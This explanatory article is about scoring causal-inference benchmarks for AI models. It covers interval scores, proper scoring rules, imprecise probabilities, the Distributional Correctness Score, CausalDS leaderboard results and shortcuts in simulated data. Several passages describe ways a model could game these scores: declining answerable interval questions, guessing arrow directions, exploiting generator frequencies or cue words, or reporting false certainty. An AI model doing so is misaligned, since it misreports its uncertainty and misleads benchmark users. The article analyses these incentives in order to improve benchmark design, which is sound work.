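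In one front-door task, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from about −0.048 to 0.013. That interval is 0.061 wide and misses the true effect by 0.073, so its interval score is 0.061 + 40 × 0.073 = 2.98. All eight leading models missed the true effect on this task in all three runs. They chose a suitable method, but noise in the measurements made the relationships look weaker than they were, and the models' intervals didn't allow for that.

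Leban and colleagues classify 72% of the misses as intervals that were centered on the truth but too narrow. The typical one would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide. However, their test for "centered" is lenient because it divides the error by one plus the size of the true effect. By that measure, Fable's estimate was off by only 9%, although it missed 86% of the effect. Some of these intervals were therefore in the wrong place as well as too narrow, and the models needed a better correction for noise in addition to wider intervals.

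GLM 5.3 had the best coverage, and when one of its centered intervals missed, it typically needed to be 1.8 times as wide to contain the correct value. GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B had the worst coverage, and their centered misses typically needed to be 6 to 8 times as wide.

Models can do much better when they can check their work. In a small separate test, Kimi K2.6 gave 90% intervals for individual outcomes that contained 88% to 90% of the true values. One likely reason is that an agent can test these intervals on rows it has set aside, but it can't do the same for treatment effects because no row of the table contains one.

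Models are also overconfident on questions that involve no causal analysis. In 2025, Elliot Epstein and colleagues introduced FermiEval, which asks models for rough estimates of quantities they are unlikely to know exactly. The models' 99% confidence intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Leban and colleagues cite similar results from tests by Renda and colleagues (2025) and Hobor and colleagues (2026).

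Epstein and colleagues largely corrected the problem by widening the intervals according to the size of past errors. This raised coverage to 99% and roughly halved the average interval score. But the method requires a record of true answers to similar questions. If an agent adjusted its intervals this way on a benchmark made up of worlds A and B, it would learn to shrink the correct bounds to "0 to 0.30".

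### Limiting the cost of one bad miss

The interval score has no upper limit, so one confident miss can outweigh many good answers. Greenberg imagines a forecaster who gives a 90% interval from 1 billion to 1.000000001 billion when the answer is 10. The penalty would be about 20 billion points.

Less extreme cases occur in practice. On the hard exam in *CausalDS*, GPT-6 Astra's interval scores, scaled to the size of the effect, averaged 41.8, but only 1.5 when counting just the best of its three attempts at each task. *CausalDS* therefore caps each task's score at 10 before averaging. Even with the cap, weak intervals helped put Astra fourth on that exam, although it had the highest pass rate on the right-or-wrong questions.

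Capping the penalty weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose an effect is either 0 or 3, and a forecaster thinks it is probably 3. The penalty for answering "0 to 3" is 3 points. The penalty for answering "exactly 3" is zero if the answer is right and 40 × 3 = 120 points if it is wrong. Without a cap, "exactly 3" is the better answer only if the forecaster is more than 97.5% sure. With a 10-point cap, the forecaster only needs to be more than 70% sure.

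Using the median score instead of the average would weaken the incentive further, because a model could be wildly overconfident on almost half of the tasks without affecting its result. When Leban and colleagues used the median, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from eighth to fourth on the realistic exam, and GLM 5.3 fell from first to fourth on the hard one.

A better way to reduce the penalty for a miss is to ask for 80% intervals. The penalty then falls from 40 to 10 points for each unit by which the true value lies outside the interval, and honest reporting is still the best strategy. But the benchmark no longer tests whether a model can judge rare outcomes.

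### Causal graphs with undetermined arrows

Sometimes the possible answers are a set of causal graphs instead of a range of numbers. Suppose an agent has to work out what causes what from daily data on rain, sprinkler use, whether the lawn is wet, and umbrella sales. Assume no common causes are missing from the data.

Rain and sprinkler use are unrelated overall, but they are related on days when the lawn is wet, because if the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. This pattern shows that rain and the sprinkler each make the lawn wet. Rain and umbrella sales are also related, but the data cannot show which caused the other, because they would look the same either way. People know the answer only from the variables' names, so a benchmark meant to test reasoning from data should use neutral names.

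A common way to score a graph is F1, which is twice the number of correct arrows divided by the sum of the number submitted and the number in the true graph. The true graph here has three arrows. An agent that submits only the two that the data determine scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.80. An agent that also guesses the third scores 1 if the guess is right and 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67 if it is wrong. Guessing by coin flip therefore averages 0.83, which is higher than the score for leaving the third arrow out.

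The same thing happens with larger graphs. Suppose an agent has submitted k arrows, all correct, and the true graph has m. Adding a guess that has probability p of being right changes the expected score from 2k/(k + m) to 2(k + p)/(k + m + 1). The score rises if p is greater than k/(k + m), which is below 50% if any arrows are missing. One of the two directions must have at least a 50% chance, so an agent that knows two variables are linked always raises its expected score by guessing the likelier direction.

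The solution is to grade each link against what the data can show. The author lists all the graphs that would produce the same pattern of related and unrelated variables. If every graph on the list has the same arrow between two variables, that arrow is the correct answer. If the graphs disagree, the correct answer is "linked, direction undetermined", and an arrow in either direction counts as an error. In the lawn example, the honest agent gets all three links right, and the guesser gets two.

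Scoring against a single full graph is fair if the question supplies the arrow directions some other way. On the realistic exam in *CausalDS*, 12 of the 17 graph tasks require arrows, and the other five require only which variables are linked. The stories state every direct cause, which determines all the arrows.

The answer key also depends on the assumptions and the kind of data. If the question says that all effects are linear and the random influences don't follow a bell curve, the data can sometimes reveal causal directions that would otherwise remain open. An experiment can too. If a shop doubled its umbrella sales by offering a discount on randomly chosen days, and it rained no more often on those days, that would rule out an arrow from umbrellas to rain.

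## Scoring stated probabilities when the data leave the matter open

An agent could also answer the hospital question with probabilities, such as a 40% chance that the average treatment effect is 0.30 and a 60% chance that it is 0. Such an answer is more informative than a pair of bounds because it weights some values between them more than others. People disagree about whether the data can ever justify such weighting, and the disagreement affects how a benchmark can score the answer.

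### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. For an event to which the forecaster gives probability f, the two standard examples are:

- the Brier score, which is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't;
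- the logarithmic score, which is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't.

Both are penalties, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance that the hospital is in world A, where the effect is 0.30, and a 60% chance that it is in world B, where the effect is 0. The table shows the forecaster's expected penalty for four possible reports. The last column uses a simpler rule, in which the penalty equals the probability placed on the wrong world.

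| Stated chance of world A | Brier | Logarithmic | Probability on the wrong world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under the first two rules, the forecaster does best by honestly reporting 40%. The simpler rule isn't proper, though it looks reasonable, because it lets the forecaster do best by claiming to be certain of world B.

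### The Bayesian answer

Bayesians hold that any unknown quantity can have a probability distribution, whether or not the data identify it. An analyst starts with a distribution called a prior and updates it as data arrive. With enough data, almost any two analysts will come to agree about an identified quantity, but they may never agree about an unidentified one.

In the hospital example, the effect is 0.15 + 0.5(q − r), where q and r are the two unknown recovery rates. The table of outcomes is equally probable whatever q and r are, so it doesn't favor one pair over another. The data fix the bounds on the effect, and the prior determines the distribution of belief between them.

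Here are three analysts who have seen the same table:

| Prior | Mean effect | Chance that treatment helps |
|---|---|---|
| q and r equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 76% |
| q probably high, r probably low | 0.32 | 96% |
| q probably low, r probably high | −0.02 | 44% |

In the second row, q is distributed like the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1, and r like the lower of two. The third row swaps the two. All three priors allow every value between the bounds, and data from a million more patients would not change any of these figures.

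For a Bayesian, the honest answer when the data leave a question open is still a probability distribution, but a wide one, and an ordinary proper score can grade it. For a numerical quantity, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It takes the Brier score for the question "is the value below this threshold?" at every possible threshold, then adds up the results. If a forecaster gives a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the true value.

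The next table applies it to the two-world question, again with world A making up 40% of cases.

| Answer | World A | World B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, with certainty | 0 | 0.300 | 0.180 |
| 0, with certainty | 0.300 | 0 | 0.120 |
| First analyst's distribution | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 40% on 0.30 and 60% on 0 | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.072 |

The first analyst beats both invented numbers without knowing anything about the benchmark's generator, so this score improves on grading point answers. But the advantage depends on the generator. If it picked world A only 20% of the time, "0, with certainty" would average 0.060 and beat the first analyst. As with the interval score, an agent that has learned how often the generator picks each world always gets the best result.

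### Is any single distribution justified?

Many philosophers and statisticians reject the Bayesian starting point. They argue that when the evidence doesn't favor any particular distribution, an honest belief is a set of distributions. This approach is called *imprecise probability*. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, give the example of an urn with ten balls. You saw three red balls go in but didn't see the color of the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball is at least 30%, and nothing you know supports a more exact figure.

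The set can contain separate probabilities rather than a continuous range. In another of their examples, you find a coin near a factory that makes only two kinds of trick coin, one landing heads 25% of the time and the other 75%. Your belief could then consist of only those two probabilities.

A set of probabilities can show the difference between knowing that the odds are even and not knowing the odds. If limited to one number, someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about an event might both say "50%". With a set, the second person could say "anywhere from 0 to 100%". In the two-world question, a test-taker who has no idea how the benchmark's author chose the worlds could give that range for world A.

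Averaging the distributions in a set can also produce a belief found in none of them. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes two experts who agree that two events are unrelated. One expert gives the events probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the other gives them 60% and 80%. In the average of their distributions, the first event has a probability of 50%, but this rises to 56% if the second event happens. The average contains an association that both experts deny, which is a serious fault if the question is about causation.

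The main objection to sets is that they can leave a decision open. If the three analysts' distributions are all acceptable, the chance that treatment helps is anywhere from 44% to 96%, and the hospital can't rank its options by expected benefit without an extra rule, such as minimax regret, described earlier. A Bayesian would say that anyone who has to act will behave as if they held one distribution, so they may as well state it.

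### Why no score works for sets

If the honest answer is a set of probabilities, a benchmark needs a score that rewards reporting that set honestly. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that no real-valued score can be strictly proper for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. Later work usually cites the 2012 journal version.

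A short argument shows why. It assumes, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler do, that the score is a single number, depends only on the report and the outcome, and has no sudden jumps as the report changes.

1. Each report has one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If report X's penalties are no higher than report Y's in either case, someone who believes Y loses nothing by reporting X. A strictly proper score can't allow this.
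2. No two reports can therefore have the same penalty if the event happens. If they did, the one with the lower penalty in the other case would be at least as good in both, and if those penalties were also equal, either report could replace the other.
3. Single probabilities can satisfy this condition because they lie on a line. As the stated probability rises from 0 to 1, the penalty if the event happens can fall all the way.
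4. Intervals have two ends, so their reports can go around in a loop. Start at "40% to 40%", raise the upper end to get "40% to 60%", raise the lower end to get "60% to 60%", and then lower both ends together until they are back at 40%.
5. The penalty if the event happens must return to its starting value. Since it can't jump, it must take some value twice along the way, at two different reports. Step 2 ruled that out.

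At least one honest forecaster can therefore report something else without scoring worse. A scoring rule can even penalize the honest report. Suppose a benchmark scores an interval by averaging the Brier scores of its two ends. "40% to 60%" then gets a penalty of 0.26 whether or not the event happens, while the falsely precise "50%" gets only 0.25.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a related result that doesn't need the assumption about jumps. They require the honest report to do at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set. If a forecaster has no idea, that set includes certainty that the event will happen, so "0 to 100%" must score at least as well as "100%" when it does. If a forecaster is certain the event will happen, "100%" must score at least as well as "0 to 100%". The two reports must therefore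 earn the same score when the event happens. Extending this reasoning shows that every interval, and every probability short of certainty, must earn the same score, which leaves forecasters with no reason to lie but also no reason to learn anything.

Philosophers draw different conclusions from the impossibility result. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would weaken the requirement so that a forecaster's own belief need only be one of the best reports, not the single best. They report that James Joyce, who defends imprecise beliefs, would instead give up the idea that a single number can measure accuracy, and that Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb see the result as a further reason to reject imprecise beliefs.

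### A randomized way round

Singh and colleagues propose involving the decision-maker who will use the forecast. The decision-maker needs a method for turning an interval into an action, such as acting on its midpoint. If the forecaster knows that method and receives a share of the resulting benefit, it can work out which report is in its interest.

If the decision-maker always uses the same method to act on an interval, different reports can earn the same score. Using the midpoint, for example, leads to the same action for "40% to 60%" as for "50%". Planning for the worst case also leaves several intervals tied. The decision-maker therefore draws the method at random after receiving the report. For instance, a weight of one quarter on the upper end turns "40% to 60%" into 45%. The forecaster knows how the weights are drawn but not which one will come up.

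For each possible weight, the forecaster applies the same weight to its own beliefs. If it believes "40% to 60%", the best forecast is 45% for a weight of one quarter and 50% for a weight of one half. Only the honest interval gives the best forecast for every weight. With the Brier score and all weights equally likely, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.2467 for the honest interval and 0.2500 for "50%". In Singh and colleagues' simulation with this belief, the honest report also had the best expected score.

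The proof works only if every weight is possible and the decision-maker has exactly one best action for each probability. It also treats a set as equivalent to the range it spans, so the two trick coins count the same as a coin whose bias could be anything from 25% to 75%.

The most demanding assumption is that the forecaster adopts the decision-maker's weights when it judges how well it will score. A leaderboard doesn't apply those weights, because it records actual scores. An answer of "40% to 60%" is scored as forecasts spread evenly over that range, which gives an average Brier penalty of 0.2533 whether or not the event happens. The penalty is 0.25 for "50%" and averages 0.333 for "0 to 100%". If developers trained a model on its actual scores, it would learn to report "50%" instead of a range that shows its ignorance. The proposal is therefore unsuitable for a benchmark that developers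 train against, though it might suit a cooperative expert advising a hospital.

Schervish and colleagues take a different approach, which keeps ordinary proper scores and looks at every single-number forecast that the forecaster would find acceptable. For the trick coin and the Brier score, the result depends on what counts as acceptable:

- If a forecast must be the best one under some probability in the set, only 25% and 75% are acceptable, which recovers the belief exactly.
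- If it is enough that no other forecast is better under every probability in the set, everything from 25% to 75% is acceptable.
- If the forecaster wants the smallest worst-case penalty, only 50% is acceptable.

This shows how to work out a set from a full list of acceptable forecasts. It doesn't reward anyone for supplying the list, and a grader who sees only one forecast can't tell which set it came from.

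### OpenEstimate

Ordinary proper scores work much better when the target is a fact that the model hasn't seen. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The statistics came from a US health survey (NHANES), a database of company funding (PitchBook) and job listings (Glassdoor). They combine up to three randomly chosen conditions, so most of the answers probably don't appear in any training text, but anyone with the data can calculate them.

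Each model chose a type of prior distribution, such as a bell curve, and set its center and width. The researchers compared these priors with estimates from a few randomly drawn records. The table shows how often the center of o4-mini's prior was closer to the truth than the estimate from the records.

| Source | 5 records | 10 records | 20 records | 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 37.0% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
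| PitchBook | 50.8% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| NHANES | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |

Renda and colleagues summarize the models' priors as worth about five records, but that is a rough average. On the health survey, o4-mini's prior was worth between 10 and 20 records, while on the job listings it was worth fewer than five. Adding o4-mini's prior to five records still gave a better estimate than the records alone about 70% of the time for all three sources.

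The models were worse at judging their own uncertainty. They tended to overestimate, so the true values fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions more than 25% of the time. On the company data, even the best models captured 80% of the true values only within three standard deviations of the center, whereas a well-calibrated bell curve captures about 95% within two. Changing the prompt, the reasoning effort or the way of asking made little difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

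OpenEstimate can use a proper score because records settle the answers to its questions, as they do for a small town's population, even though the model lacks those records. A good prior on these questions reflects knowledge of the real world. The results therefore don't show how models would distribute probability over the possible values of an effect that no amount of such data could determine.

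### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for multiple-choice questions that include "I don't know" as an option. Let C be the probability a model places on the correct answer, W the total on wrong answers, and K the probability on "I don't know". The Distributional Correctness Score, or DCS, is

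DCS = (C − W) × (1 − K).

The score runs from −1, when all the probability is on wrong answers, to 1, when it is all on the correct answer. Putting it all on "I don't know" gives 0. A benchmark author can penalize errors more heavily by giving W, the probability on wrong answers, a larger weight than C, the probability on the correct answer.

Burns compares two models that accuracy would not distinguish, since both place 40% on the correct answer. The first puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12.

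But what should a model report if it knows the rule? Suppose it is 60% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes:

| Yes / No / "I don't know" | Score if yes | Score if no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% / 0% | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 60% / 0% / 40% | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.07 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model scores best by claiming to be certain. In general, the best report puts all the probability on the most likely answer if that answer's probability is above a threshold (50% with equal weights), and all of it on "I don't know" otherwise. For a model that maximizes its expected score, the DCS is therefore equivalent to an ordinary error penalty, and the reported probabilities no longer show how uncertain the model is.

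Burns acknowledges that the DCS is "intentionally not a proper scoring rule", arguing that factual questions have settled answers, so a score should discourage confident errors rather than elicit calibrated probabilities. That may be reasonable for measuring models that weren't trained on the score. But the DCS doesn't help with unidentified targets if the answer key still contains the simulated effect, because guessing "0" in the two-world question is still rewarded, as it is under an error penalty of 1.

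Burns adapted 12 existing benchmarks and tested six small open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. Burns calculated the probabilities from how likely each model was to produce each answer, including an added "I don't know". On six of the benchmarks, every model had a negative score. The highest score on any benchmark was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where its accuracy was 67.8%. Averaged over all 12 benchmarks, every model scored below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

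Burns reads the negative scores as signs of overconfidence, but the number of options also matters. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers and "I don't know" scores (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.8 = −0.32, although it isn't confident about anything. With two answers, an even spread scores 0. This may explain why scores were mostly slightly above zero on two-option benchmarks such as COPA and PIQA, which test common sense, and negative on most benchmarks with more options.

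Llama 3.1 8B got 0% accuracy on PIQA but a slightly positive score. A positive score requires more probability on the correct answer than on the wrong one, so "I don't know" must have been the model's top choice on at least some of the questions. An author who uses the DCS should therefore publish the score of an even spread of probability alongside the results.

### Taking away the reward for knowing the generator

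Another kind of score allows "I don't know" as an answer and is still proper. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores students' reviews of one another's homework, in which a student may say nothing about a point, such as whether a step of a proof is correct. It treats silence as a report of how often that point is true in general. One rule it describes always gives silence half a point and sets the other scores so that a guess based only on the general frequency also earns half a point on average.

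Applied to the two-world question, with world A making up 40% of cases, the rule gives these scores:

| Answer | Score in world A | Score in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "World A" | 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| "World B" | 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An agent that has learned only the generator's frequencies gains nothing by guessing, and a small penalty for naming a world would make "I don't know" the best answer. But the author has to calculate the frequencies separately for each group of questions that look alike, because if world A were more common in stories about surgery than in stories about drugs, an agent could score better by guessing from the topic.

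### What a benchmark can ask for

The safest probability to request is the chance that the target is unidentified, because the author can prove whether it is and score the response with the Brier rule. Suppose a benchmark requests this probability for both questions in a matched pair, where the target is unidentified in the first and identified in the second. A model that gives 90% both times has an average penalty of (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. One that gives 50% both times averages 0.25, and one that correctly gives 90% and then 10% averages 0.01. The generator's choice of world doesn't affect these scores.

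An author who wants a full distribution over an unidentified effect can state the prior in the question. If the hospital question says that q and r are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that treatment helps is 76%. The grader can then compare the model's answer with that figure instead of with the simulated effect. Every model has the same information, and the question tests whether it can do the Bayesian calculation.

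If the question doesn't supply a prior, the grader can't say which of the three analysts is right. It can still check whether a distribution leaves out values that the data allow. All three analysts would pass, while a model that put all its probability between 0.25 and 0.35 would fail. But a model could still pass by putting 99.9% of its probability on 0.30 and spreading the rest thinly between the bounds. An author could require a minimum amount of probability near each bound, but the data can't determine what that minimum should be.

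## Combining the scores and testing them against cheap strategies

Even if each question is scored fairly, the total can favor a model that invents numbers. The total depends on how many unidentified questions the benchmark contains and on how its author adds up different kinds of error.

### How the mix of questions changes the ranking

Suppose a model gets the right number on 90% of identified questions. Each correct response earns one point, and each error earns zero. If a share u of the questions is unidentified, the model averages 0.9(1 − u) if it never abstains, and 0.9(1 − u) + u if it recognizes every unidentified question. A program that always answers "not identifiable" averages u.

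| Strategy | 10% unidentified | 50% unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Recognizes every unidentified question | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Always abstains | 0.10 | 0.50 |

When 10% of the questions are unidentified, perfect judgment about when to abstain adds only 0.10 to the score. A developer could gain almost as much (0.09) by getting the last tenth of the identified questions right. When 50% are unidentified, a program that doesn't read the questions scores higher than a model that solves nine out of ten identified ones. The two tie when about 47% of the questions are unidentified.

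The mix of questions can also decide which of two serious models scores higher. Suppose a bold model never abstains and gets 95% of identified questions right, while a careful one gets 80% right and recognizes 60% of the unidentified questions. They tie at 0.76 when 20% of the questions are unidentified. At 10%, the bold model leads by 0.855 to 0.78, and at 30% the careful model leads by 0.74 to 0.665.

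Nobody knows how often real users ask unidentified questions, so no mix of identified and unidentified questions is clearly right. *CausalDS* includes 16% unidentified questions in its realistic exam and 28% in its hard one. An author can publish the success rates on the two kinds separately, so that readers can combine them for whatever mix they expect. If a leaderboard needs one number, the author can average the two rates with stated weights, which won't change when more questions of one kind are added.

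### How intervals outweigh abstention in CausalDS

The makers of *CausalDS* combine its results into a single score, where lower is better. Leban and colleagues weight each component by its number of tasks, which makes the formula easy to take apart. If an exam has N tasks, N times the score is the sum of:

- the number of failures on right-or-wrong tasks, including wrong decisions about abstaining;
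- the number of point estimates times their median error;
- the interval scores, each divided by 1 plus the size of the true effect and capped at 10;
- the number of graph and set tasks times their median error.

GPT-6 Astra made nearly every abstention decision correctly on the hard exam but came fourth. The table shows where the top four models lost points. The last component was zero for all four.

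| Model | Right-or-wrong tasks failed | Loss from those failures | Loss from numerical answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 27.0% | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.6% | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.1% | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Astra failed the fewest right-or-wrong tasks of the four and GLM failed the most, yet GLM came first. A wrong decision about abstaining adds 1 to the sum, while one bad interval can add 10. If Astra had invented an answer to all 56 unidentified questions, its score would have risen by 0.28, less than half of what its numerical answers added.

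Fourth place isn't absurd, because overconfident intervals can do real harm, but the total shows little about which model declines to answer when it should. Changing the cap to 5 or 20, or giving the components equal weight, leaves Astra fourth. Leban and colleagues also publish a summary that averages each model's ranks on the components, which puts Astra second, behind Fable. Using ranks keeps large errors from dominating, but ranks ignore how far apart the models are and can change when another model is added.

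A single interval can also change a model's total by more than the gap between several models. On the realistic exam's question with almost no comparable treated and untreated people, Astra's capped scores were 0.22, 10 and 0.23 in three runs. On an exam of 100 tasks, that difference changes the total by almost 0.10, while only 0.03 separated second place from seventh.

### When declining beats an honest interval

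The formula also creates an incentive to decline questions that have answers. This is an inference from the published rules, and Leban and colleagues don't discuss it.

When a model wrongly declines an identified question, the grader records one failure and doesn't score the answer in any other way. The task moves from the numerical group to the right-or-wrong group, so N stays the same. If s is the normalized interval score, capped at 10, then on an identified interval task:

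- declining adds 1/N to the total;
- answering adds s/N.

A model that is certain an effect is identified therefore does better by denying it whenever it expects s to be above 1.

Claude Fable 5.1's interval for the front-door effect of −0.121 had an interval score of 2.98, so s was 2.98/1.121 = 2.66. The penalty for wrongly calling the effect unidentified would have been only 1. A model also can't avoid a large penalty by giving the widest possible interval. For a yes-or-no outcome, "−1 to 1" always contains the effect, but its width is 2, so s is close to 2 when the effect is small.

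The hard exam has 59 identified interval tasks, and the grader accepts an abstention on all of them. Every model's average s on these tasks was above 1, even with the cap. If Astra had declined all 59, its pass rate would have fallen from 90% to 56%. But its total would have improved from 0.73 to about 0.35, enough to put it first.

Point estimates create the opposite incentive. They are scored only on their median error, so one wild guess barely changes the score, while declining still adds 1/N. A model that is equally unsure in both cases therefore scores better by guessing when the question asks for a number and declining when it asks for an interval.

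The task prompts give the answer format but not this formula, so there is no reason to think the models exploited it. The danger is that developers might train models on the total score. One remedy is to score a model that declines an identified interval task as if it had submitted an uninformative interval, such as "−1 to 1" for a yes-or-no outcome. Because the interval score is proper, a model's honest interval should score at least as well on average, as long as the cap doesn't interfere. For outcomes without limits, the substitute could be the interval from a simple standard analysis.

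The scoring also needs a rule for missing answers. Leban and colleagues average numerical errors over valid submissions only, so an agent that leaves an unreadable file avoids the penalty for a bad interval. They list the number of valid answers beside the score, so readers can notice when some are missing.

### Strategies to run before release

An author can find many such faults by grading a few programs that do little or no reasoning:

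- One gives a number for every question.
- One always answers "not identifiable", and another always answers "I don't know".
- One declines whenever the story contains a word such as "unobserved", "latent" or "hidden".
- One gives the average value that the generator produces for that type of question.
- One declines every request for an interval, and another submits empty files.

To build the program that uses averages, the author can run the generator thousands of times and record the results for each type of question. The most common value is worth trying too, since the best constant answer depends on the scoring rule.

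The next table applies some of these strategies to a benchmark made of matched pairs, so half of its questions are unidentified. Correct responses earn 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and anything else loses 1 point. Unless otherwise noted in the table, a strategy that gives a number for an identified question is right 90% of the time.

| Strategy | Correct responses | Average score | Pairs with both halves right |
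|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a number | 45% | −0.10 | 0% |
| Always says "not identifiable" | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Declines on cue words, found in half of the pairs | 47.5% | −0.05 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin to decide whether to decline | 47.5% | −0.05 | 22.5% |
| Gives the generator's average, right for 10% of identified questions | 5% | −0.90 | 0% |
| Recognizes every unidentified question | 95% | 0.90 | 90% |

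When only correct responses count, the program that always says "not identifiable" beats the model that always gives a number. The penalty brings every simple strategy down to zero or below, but only because half of the questions are unidentified. With a penalty of L, always saying "not identifiable" earns a positive score when the share of unidentified questions is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for L = 1 and 75% for L = 3.

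A score that counts pairs is harder to game, since even the coin toss succeeds on fewer than a quarter of them. The cue-word program scores zero because this example assumes that both halves of a pair contain the same cue words. If the wording differs between halves in a real benchmark, running the program will reveal it.

We can estimate how two of these strategies would do on *CausalDS*. On the hard exam, the answer key sets 97 tasks to be graded right or wrong, and 56 of them have unidentified targets. A program that always abstained would pass 58% of the 97, while Gemma 4 26B passed an average of about 54%. The leaderboard's main pass rate penalizes this strategy by also counting every wrongly declined numerical task as a failure, so the program would score below 30%. The drawback is that the number of tasks counted then differs among the leaderboard's models, from 97 to 113 on the hard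 exam.

The cue-word strategy would be more successful. The story generator has to mention every variable, including hidden ones, and under the benchmark's rules an effect can be unidentified only if something relevant is hidden. A program that declined whenever a story mentioned a hidden variable would therefore decline every unidentified question. On the hard exam, it would also wrongly decline at least 30 front-door questions, which have a hidden cause but an identified effect. The realistic exam has only two front-door questions on which a model is allowed to decline, so it protects much less against this strategy.

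### A shortcut in simulated data

New questions protect a benchmark against models that have memorized the answers, but not against models that have learned the generator's habits. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found a clear case in causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables cause which. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.)

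Researchers often test discovery methods on simulated data in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. Suppose A causes B, and B = 0.8A + noise. If A and the noise each have a variance of 1, B has a variance of 0.8² + 1 = 1.64. Since noise is added at each step, variance tends to increase along a causal chain, and sorting the variables by variance often recovers the causal order.

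Reisach and colleagues measure this with "varsortability", the share of causal paths that run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations and above 0.71 in commonly used nonlinear ones. High values are likely under the usual settings, which draw the size of each weight evenly between 0.5 and 2. Two-thirds of the weights are therefore above 1, which in a simple pair of variables is enough to make the effect vary more than its cause.

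The researchers then built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to choose each variable's causes from those before it. On the standard simulations, it matched leading methods such as NOTEARS and GOLEM, which search for the graph that best fits the data. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, the leading methods failed to recover the true graph, or even the set of graphs that can't be distinguished from it using the data.

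Minimizing squared error can produce this shortcut even if nobody intended it. For two variables, a graph's error is the variance of the cause plus the variance in the effect that the cause doesn't explain. In the example, the correct arrow from A to B has an error of 1 + 1 = 2, and the reversed arrow has an error of 1.64 + 0.61 = 2.25, so minimizing the error gives the correct arrow. Recording A in millimeters instead of centimeters multiplies its variance by 100. The errors become 101 for the correct arrow and about 62.6 for the reversed one, so the method now gives the reversed arrow, although the causal relationship is the same.

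If the noise follows a bell curve with unknown variance, data on these two variables fit either direction equally well, so the direction is unidentified. The simulation's scale then gives a hint that real data may not contain. Using the same units for both variables doesn't solve this. In an example from Reisach and colleagues, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target. Both distances can be in centimeters, but the effect may vary much less than its cause.

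A similar shortcut worked in a climate-themed causal discovery competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The size of ordinary regression coefficients indicated which causal links existed, so plain regression on the raw data beat specialized discovery methods.

Giving every variable the same variance removes the most obvious clue, but Reisach and colleagues show that the same simulations leave a pattern in how the variables vary together, which a method could exploit. Benchmark designers who remove one shortcut should therefore rerun the simple strategies and add new ones that target the remaining patterns. Publishing these strategies' scores beside the models' scores also lets readers judge how much of a good result needed causal reasoning.

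### Repeated runs

A model can also pass by luck. If it randomly declines an unidentified question 60% of the time, it will decline at least once in three runs 94% of the time, but in all three only 22% of the time. A model that declines the same 60% of the questions in every run has the same average but is consistent.

Leban and colleagues' results show this difference. The table covers the hard exam's 22 unidentified questions that ask for an average treatment effect.

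| Model | Average correctly declined | Declined in at least one of three runs | Declined in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.4% | 100% | 86.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 68.2% | 81.8% | 59.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 47.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 39.4% | 59.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.4% | 40.9% | 31.8% |

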